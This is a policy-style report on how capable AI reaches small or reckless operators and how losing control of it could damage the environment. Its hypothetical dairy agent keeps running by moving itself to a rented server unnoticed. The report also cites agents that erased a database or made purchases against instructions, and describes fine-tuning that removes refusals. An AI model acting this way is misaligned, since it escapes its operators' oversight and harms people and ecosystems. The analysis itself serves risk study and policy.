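# Loss of control over AI by small or reckless actors, and the environmental damage that could follow

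## What is meant by small actors, loss of control and environmental damage

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Such a loss could start outside the leading laboratories, with someone who has few resources or little caution, such as a small firm, a lone enthusiast or a large company in a hurry. They might run a capable system that somebody else built, without adequate safeguards, and lose control of it. If the system can act on the physical world, it may then damage the natural environment, including air, water, soil or living things.

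In a hypothetical case, two people run a company that manages wastewater treatment for small dairies. They download an AI model, remove the training that makes it refuse risky instructions, connect it to the control panels of eleven dairies and tell it to cut the electricity bill. The blowers that push air into the treatment tanks use a lot of power, so the system turns them down at night, but the bacteria that break down the waste need that air. Half-treated effluent runs into a river, the oxygen in the water falls, and fish die. The owners switch off their office computer, but the blowers stay low. Some weeks earlier, after a power cut, the system had moved the job to a rented server to keep it running, and neither owner had read the log. They need four days to find the server. The owners meant no harm, and the system was pursuing the goal they gave it throughout.

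### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they show the model an immense number of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, describes the main stage of training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the price of one top-tier chip at $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024.

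Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of material, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the two dairy contractors used it to undo that training. Inference is the use of the model after training, when somebody types a request and the model computes an answer.

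An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it over the internet. For a small actor, the difference is mostly cost, because anyone who downloads the weights skips the expensive initial training and pays only for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning.

A model by itself produces text, images or other output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a pump controller, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can supervise it. The operator is often not the developer, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know that the operator exists.

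### Small actors and reckless actors

A small actor is a person, group, firm or weak state with far less money, staff and computing power than a leading AI laboratory. This definition is relative, so it includes organisations not ordinarily called small, such as a manufacturer with three hundred employees that could not pay for one leading training run. A reckless actor, of any size, runs an AI system without precautions proportionate to the harm the system could do. Being small and being reckless are separate conditions, although they often go together. The table gives one invented example of each combination.

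| | Precautions match the possible harm | Precautions fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **Few resources** | A university group lets an agent run a test tank that has no internet connection and a hand-operated drain valve | The two dairy contractors |
| **Many resources** | A leading laboratory tries an agent on a simulated plant first and keeps staff on watch day and night | A chemical multinational puts an agent in charge of forty plants and then abolishes the night shift |

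The threat covers every combination of funding and care except the well-funded, careful laboratory. That laboratory can lose control of a system too, but its case raises other questions, and it has the staff to notice and the money to respond. The university group takes reasonable precautions and is included only because it has few resources to fall back on if they fail. If a student plugs in the wrong cable on a Friday evening, there is no security team to notice and no budget to clean up afterwards. The group's risk is still lower than the contractors', and treating the two alike would be poor policy. The multinational has money but takes too little care, so rules that keep powerful models away from people without money would do nothing about it.

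### Loss of control and its three conditions

The definition of loss of control at the head of this section comes from Bengio and colleagues. It requires that the AI be outside "anyone's" control, so it does not cover a thief who copies a model and directs it, because somebody still controls the model. The clause about cost is newer, and the glossary of the same work still uses the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) had pointed out that the older wording leaves open whether control counts as lost when regaining it is possible but very hard and expensive. Under the newer wording, it does.

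The dairy case does not meet this standard, since the owners found the server in four days and shut it down. This report uses the wider term "uncontrolled system" for any system that is still running although its operator no longer directs it or can no longer stop it. The term covers every loss of control, but also many cases that would never amount to one because someone else can shut the system down with a password or a power switch.

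Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold together:

- **Capability.** The system has abilities that could undermine human control. Their list includes acting on long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and making copies of itself.
- **Propensity.** The system tends to use those abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control, either because somebody directs it to or because its training left it with goals that conflict with what people intended.
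- **Opportunity.** People put the system where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. Here the authors look at how critical the surrounding equipment is, what channels the system has to the outside world, and what it has authority to do.

In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities but fell short of what loss of control would take.

A small actor influences the three conditions unevenly. It adds almost nothing to capability, which comes with the downloaded model. It can change propensity by fine-tuning, and it controls opportunity almost entirely, since it decides whether the agent gets a payment card, an internet connection or control of valves. The conditions also interact, because a system needs less capability to escape weaker oversight, which matters especially when operators are careless. The dairy agent did not have to deceive anyone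 because nobody was monitoring it. But the standard is *anyone's* control, so a system that has escaped two inattentive owners must still evade the server company, the police and the dairies' own electricians.

### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a failed shopping errand to the end of humanity. To clarify the term, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then sorted the scenarios into three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

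*Deviation* covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. Both examples given are real digital incidents. A coding system erased a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost, for instance by shutting down or replacing critical servers. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main case. Of the 12 priced scenarios, eight fell into the bounded class and four into the strict one. All 12 are scenarios from the literature, not recorded events.

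Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper, partly because none of the concrete scenarios they found was that mild. Even the least costly came to about $30 billion. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be read literally to include the erased database. They think this reading is too broad, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant effect on the whole EU market.

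They draw the line between deviation and the bounded degree at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage. The figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event. They warn that none of their boundaries is exact, and this one looks too high for environmental harm. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and an agent that mishandles pumps or valves is more like these than like an attack on data.

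Money is also an awkward measure of environmental damage. Stix and colleagues chose it as a workable stand-in and say it may not be the best one. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart has no place for an event that costs little but is permanent, such as the loss of a snail species found only in a single spring. They sorted the 12 scenarios into seven kinds of outcome, none of which is environmental damage as such. The closest is disruption of critical infrastructure.

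Many of the accidents that are easy to imagine small actors causing, including the dairy case, would count as deviations. That is a reason to keep them in proportion, but not to ignore them. As Stix and colleagues note, one degree of loss of control can cascade into another. It may also be hard to tell, as events unfold, when control was lost.

### Active and passive loss of control

Besides these degrees of severity, loss of control can be divided by how it happens into active and passive forms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the first *International AI Safety Report*. In active loss of control, a system evades or opposes human oversight, whether or not anyone designed it to. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to a system, out of trust or because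 competitors do the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee in practice. The system itself does not resist oversight. For example, a water authority might let an AI system decide for ten years how much each farm may pump from an aquifer. If the staff who understood the aquifer retired during that time, the authority would still have the formal power to overrule the system but would lack the knowledge to use it.

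The dairy agent fits neither description well. It did, in effect, get round its owners, but it was not seeking power, and the lapse was two people forgetting to read a log rather than a society growing dependent on AI. Uuk and colleagues accept that a merely unpredictable system can also cause loss of control, but they leave such systems out of their assessment because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from. This is sensible for a study of the worst outcomes, but the omitted cases probably matter more for small operators. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to their situation. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and argues that individuals and groups can lose some of that control to AI far less capable than superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities.

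Uuk and colleagues also define loss of control from the developer's side: control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. This definition suits open-weight models less well, because developers who publish a model's weights can no longer steer any of the copies, even those that their operators fully control. For the chain of events considered here, it is more useful to define loss of control from the operator's side.

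### Accident, misuse and deliberate release

Cases also differ in what people intended. In an accident, nobody wanted the harm. In misuse, someone uses the system to cause harm and it does what that person wants. In deliberate release, which is rarer, someone sets a system running with the intention that no human, including themselves, will control it. Bengio and colleagues mention malice as a possible motive, along with the belief that less human control over AI would be good. They add that people who grow attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. It is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether the people who hold them could act on them.

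A single event can change from one of these kinds to another, because people's intentions can change or lapse while a system keeps running. Suppose an extortionist misuses an agent by setting it to interfere with a chemical works until the company pays. The police arrest him, nobody else knows how to stop the agent, and it goes on to cause a spill he never wanted, since the company would not pay a ransom for a ruined plant. From then on the event is an accident. An accident can also become misuse, if a stranger finds the contractors' forgotten server and uses the agent for his own purposes.

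Checking customers' identities may stop an extortionist, but it would not have stopped the two contractors. A working off switch helps in both cases if someone still controls it.

### Environmental damage

Environmental damage means harm to air, water, soil or living things. Examples include fish dying from lack of oxygen, solvent in groundwater, smoke from a burning warehouse, and a crop disease that spreads to wild plants. Losses confined to computers do not count, however large, unless they lead to such harm.

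The phrase "AI and the environment" more often refers to the electricity, cooling water and chip materials used by the data centres that train and run AI than to damage through an AI system's actions. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found strong evidence that AI development was using more resources such as electricity. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope and left out environmental impacts. The footprint of data centres arises when everything works as planned. It grows with the amount of computing, and the people responsible for it can choose to reduce it. Damage through a system's actions depends on what the system is connected to, and a model small enough to run on one office computer could cause a lot of it. The two overlap when an uncontrolled system keeps using power on machines that nobody knows about, but the harm from that power use is minor compared with harm such as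 a poisoned river.

Damage of this kind continues after people regain control of the system. Stix and colleagues measure persistence by how hard it is to prevent the system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the process it has already started. The second difficulty is usually slight for an erased database but may be most of the problem for a river, because the contractors can turn the blowers up within an hour of finding the server while the effluent already in the water keeps moving downstream. Their measure does not include repair, and a bed of freshwater mussels may take decades to grow back.

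## How advanced capabilities reach people with few resources

The two dairy contractors downloaded their model, which spared them the cost of training. Published weights are probably the most important way advanced AI reaches small actors, and people can keep improving a published model long after its release. Capabilities also spread through cheap rented access, free software that turns a model into an agent, theft, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

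### Published weights

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. In 2025 the site held more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on how to release advanced models safely. Five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some of the ten were about 400 times the size of others, and larger models are much harder to run at home.

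The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them, correct faults or withdraw the model altogether. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Downloaders can also remove the safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper pointed to some 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had done this.

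The supply of such models depends on the few companies that can afford to train them and are willing to give them away, and those companies could become less willing. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Chinese developers were growing more cautious. Alibaba released the newest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If other developers do the same, new capabilities may spread more slowly, but people will still have the models they have already downloaded.

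Some of the people these capabilities reach are criminals. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, who relay the finding, do not say how much of the work the model did, whether the hackers ran it on their own machines, or whether they could have carried out the attacks without it. This was misuse, not loss of control, but it is evidence that a model anyone can obtain has been useful in real attacks.

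### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model and first appearing in an open-weight model, which anyone can run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag averaged four months. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the many recalculations Epoch made from resampled results. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six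 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older. On the network, it got as far as a closed model a little under seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months.

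The table adds other estimates, including some from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of short research summaries. Another, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Date of estimate | Basis of comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Several benchmarks | 5 to 22 months, depending on the task | Epoch AI, cited by CFG |
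| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, from January 2023 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, from January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
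| October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. For example, the cyber lag may not have widened between July and October 2026, because AISI and Epoch set different tasks. The lag seems to be well under a year on most of the recent measures.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public tests. Leading laboratories also don't release some of their most capable models, so the frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure. AISI's tests probably overstate slightly how far open models lag, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

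All of these estimates also measure the age of the closed model that today's open model has matched, not how long open models will take to match today's closed model. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, had not repeated them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the leading models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

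But once a freely available model has the skill that a particular harmful act requires, it may make little difference how far ahead the best closed model is. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in, although their simulation had no defenders and was vulnerable by design. The dairy contractors' agent needed much less skill, because it only had to adjust some blowers and rent a server.

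None of the lags in the table measures skill at running pumps, handling chemicals or any other task closely related to environmental damage. AISI says outright that nobody can infer other capabilities from its cyber results.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Some models that anyone can download need hardware that not everyone has. To answer at a useful speed, a computer generally has to hold all of a model's parameters in the fast memory of its graphics cards, which do the arithmetic. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. People often compress the parameters to 4 bits each, or half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

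Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which fits on one graphics card of the kind people buy for video games. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at the same precision it needs about 1,400 GB. Data-centre cards commonly have 80 GB each, so Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of them. The first *International AI Safety Report* puts the price of a top-tier chip at $20,000 to $30,000, so the cards alone would cost between $360,000 and $540,000. Both memory figures leave out working memory, which holds the text the model is currently processing and can grow large when an agent has been running for hours.

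The contractors could buy the first machine but not the second, which the manufacturer with three hundred employees might be able to buy. People with few resources therefore face two lags. One lasts until somebody publishes weights of a given quality, and a longer one lasts until a model of that quality fits on cheap hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

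Open weights remove the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it at scale. One agent looking after eleven dairies might run on a single graphics card, but thousands of capable agents working at once need a data centre. This limits what small actors can do in tasks that depend on having many agents, such as searching large amounts of software for flaws. It does less to limit environmental accidents, because one agent connected to the wrong valve may be enough to cause one.

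### Rented access and free agent software

Small actors who cannot buy eighteen cards can rent time on somebody else's. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, or word fragment, they process. One of Alibaba's models, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Whoever runs it has to keep all 235 billion in memory but pays for much less arithmetic. A hosting company can spread the cost of the memory over thousands of customers, while a lone owner pays for the cards even when they sit idle.

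In AISI's tests, open models cost less to run than closed ones. An attempt on the simulated network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which are closed. With open models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

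At $1.19 a run, a thousand runs cost $1,190. This weakens the argument that small actors cannot afford to operate at scale, at least for work that a weaker model can do. V4-Pro got less far on the network than GLM-5.2, so some of the saving would be spent on failed attempts. Better models are also affordable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

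Renting leaves some control with the host, which can monitor customers and cut them off. Only the developer and its partners can legitimately host a closed model, but many companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer who loses one account can try elsewhere. If someone runs a model on their own hardware, no host can monitor them or cut them off.

A rented or downloaded model needs additional software to act as an agent, and that software is often free. It typically runs in a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model outputs an action, the program carries it out and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. Anyone can copy such a program and change it, for instance by deleting the step that requires human approval. CFG cites a count by GitHub, a website where programmers share code, of nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024,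 about twice as many as in 2023, though only some of these would be agent software.

For a long time the models were the weak part of this arrangement. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. Long tasks remain difficult. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the simulated network, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep following a long plan.

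### Theft

Stealing access to a model is easier than stealing the model. CrowdStrike (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' accounts with AI providers and use the models at the companies' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. One campaign sent nearly 200,000 requests in its first two minutes. This gives the criminals access to leading closed models, but only until the provider or the victim notices, and the provider's safeguards still apply.

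Theft of the weights themselves would be more serious, since the thief would have the model permanently. There is a clear incentive to steal them. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* covers five China-linked hacking groups that targeted the technology sector more than any other industry. But copying a leading model out of a technology firm is much harder than targeting the firm, and a thief who succeeded would then need the hardware to run it. A group able to do all this would probably work for a state. Small actors would benefit mainly if the thief, or someone who stole from the thief, put the weights online.

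### Distillation

Distillation transfers some of a strong model's abilities to a weaker one without requiring access to the strong model's weights. A developer sends the strong model a very large number of requests, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had distilled its model Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation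 requests with those of ordinary customers.

This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and supports export controls on advanced chips. It argues that the episode justifies those controls. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, corroboration from unnamed industry partners. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Just Security reported that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs.

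Even if every detail is right, it is unclear how much the companies gained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation requires a modest amount of text: about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into other models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained is more of an obstacle. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

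Distillation preserves narrow skills better than broad ones. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. This matters to small operators, who often want one job done cheaply and don't need a model with other abilities. A cheap distilled model might be good at adjusting blowers but very poor at predicting what happens to a river without oxygen.

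Few small actors will run distillation campaigns on the scale Anthropic describes. They are more likely to benefit when a company distills a closed model and publishes the new model's weights. Anthropic adds that a model made this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Later improvement of models already released

A published model can become more capable after its release. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. R1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, appeared in January 2025, and DeepSeek used its outputs to train several Qwen2.5 models further. The scores in the previous section belong to these models. Epoch estimates that the extra training was worth several times the original training computation on a set of difficult science questions, and orders of magnitude more on the easier mathematics problems. Nobody testing Qwen2.5 in September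 could have measured this improvement, because the R1 outputs used in the extra training did not exist yet.

Better agent software can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights, by giving the model better tools or a better way to keep notes during long tasks. Cheaper hardware can too, because it lets an operator give the same model more attempts.

Tests at release therefore show only the least that a model will be able to do. A developer may find in good faith that a model is too weak to be dangerous, publish it, and turn out to be wrong a year later, when nobody can withdraw it. For the same reason, the abilities available to small actors would keep growing for a while even if every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow. The growth would presumably slow, since a small model can learn only so much, but it is hard to say where it would stop.

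### Two effects of cheaper computation

A steady fall in the cost of computation underlies several of these channels. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of arithmetic. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money, so the leaders can stay ahead even as capabilities spread.

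Suppose a leading laboratory spends $500 million on a training run, a small firm can spend $5 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls to a third each year. If *R* is the ratio between the budgets and *g* is the factor by which costs fall each year, the firm can match the laboratory's present model after ln *R* / ln *g* years. With *R* = 100 and *g* = 3, that takes about 4.2 years. If both budgets stay the same, the laboratory can by then train a model with a hundred times as much effective computation as the firm's, and the firm will remain about 4.2 years behind.

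The four-year wait in the example is longer than the lags in the table because the firm in the example trains its own model, whereas real firms can download one. If a wealthier developer publishes its weights, the small firm's wait falls from years to months. The access effect alone would eventually bring dangerous capabilities to small actors (and would gradually erode any legal threshold based on the amount of training computation), but published weights bring those capabilities much sooner.

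The performance effect is somewhat reassuring, because the richest developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to test for such capabilities and share what they learn, so that governments can build defences before the capabilities spread. AISI likewise describes the capability lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders, too, can use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

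Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Small dairies, village waterworks and family-owned chemical stores are surely more like the hospital than like Hugging Face. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but four to seven months is very little time to replace a control panel installed twenty years ago.

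## Why small and reckless operators leave out safeguards

A safeguard can be missing because nobody built it or because somebody removed it after downloading the model. It can also work but be ignored. The two dairy contractors never set a minimum speed for the blowers, removed the model's trained refusals, and did not read the agent's log.

Casper pointed to thousands of altered models on Hugging Face. Their number suggests that removing safeguards is common, but it does not measure how many people run these models.

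Inattention is harder to measure. Help with supervision is available, at least for popular software. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that security companies published guidance on running OpenClaw, a free agent program, and that the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool to audit the program's security. But guidance helps only people who look for it, and an audit before launch doesn't show what the agent is doing weeks later.

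### Missing safety tests

An operator who wants to build suitable safeguards needs to know how the model behaves when something goes wrong, and developers often don't publish that information. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available by launch day.

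A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific matter, such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained the model to be safe was not enough. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the 857 comprised 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for the main model of a family to its other sizes. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one model with results and seven without. The rule is defensible because a smaller version may behave differently, but it lowers the percentage. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies, which name and divide their versions differently.

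The count also leaves out any tests that companies did not publish. Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA* that the companies may have tested their models privately. They must have done some testing, because Chinese companies have to run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Most of that testing concerns political content and social issues. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, did publish evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and it rated nine of them as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of the reported results do not identify the model, so a person choosing between the 15 could not use them to avoid the worst.

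None of the nine companies is a two-person firm, and several are enormous, but their habits matter here because small operators build on their work. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese model. Someone who downloads one of these models depends on whatever testing the developer did and will seldom have the staff to do much more.

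The 3.6% figure supports only limited conclusions, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies and a model without published tests may still have good safeguards. The dairy contractors also would not have learned about effluent from tests of toxicity or privacy. A more relevant finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The contractors might have learned from a loss-of-control test that their agent was liable to rent itself a server.

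### The unilateralist's curse

Better information would not stop every mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because the estimates contain random errors, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, and a larger group is likely to contain a more optimistic one. The group therefore tends to act when it should not, even though nobody is selfish and no one person's estimate leans towards optimism or pessimism. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

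Let *V* be the true value of the act, and let each person's estimate be *V* plus an error drawn from a distribution with cumulative function *F*. If *V* is negative, the probability that one person wrongly judges it to be positive is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the act is worth −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person then goes ahead 16% of the time. With five people, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, and with twenty people, 97% of the time. The average estimate among the twenty will usually still be close to −1, and most of them will decline.

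Someone is also likely to act on a much worse idea if enough people can try it. When the act is worth −3, a single person wrongly judges it worth doing about once in 740 cases, but in a group of a thousand there is a 74% chance that at least one person goes ahead. A popular open-weight model has far more than a thousand users.

These figures hold only if people's errors are independent, which is doubtful when they download the same model, read the same launch announcement and watch the same demonstration. The table shows the recalculated results for *V* = −1 when people share some or all of their error.

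| People able to act | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

When people share the same errors, it is less likely that anybody goes ahead but more likely that many go ahead together, because whatever misled the first person has misled the rest. This pattern may be worse for the environment, since regulators can probably cope with one badly run waterworks, but twenty in the same month would be much harder to handle.

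The model of the unilateralist's curse also assumes that one person's decision settles the matter for everyone. Publishing an AI model's weights fits this assumption because nobody can recall them, and so does releasing an animal. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting that a few would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Running an AI agent at a dairy is different, because the total damage depends on how many operators are careless. The curse applies to the dairy only if the system can spread beyond the machines it was meant to run.

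Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could pool their evidence, although they may not know who the others are, and even well-informed people disagree. Each person could also allow for the curse privately, by imagining that they are the most optimistic of the group and that everyone else has declined, then asking whether the act still looks worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a case where the true values of possible acts vary around zero as widely as people's errors. With two people, each should act only if their estimate of the act's value exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Finding the threshold takes some skill in statistics and a fair idea of how many others there are.

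People can instead leave the decision to a law, a vote or a single member of the group. Even letting the tallest person decide works well in the model, because the tallest person is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. In 1974, American microbiologists decided as a group to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources). The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

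People who download AI models seem unlikely to reach a similar agreement. The microbiologists belonged to one profession and could send representatives to one meeting. Downloaders are scattered and often anonymous, and few see themselves as part of a group in which the most optimistic member decides for everyone. A law can bind people who have never heard of the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that separate national laws recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an activity is the most likely to permit it.

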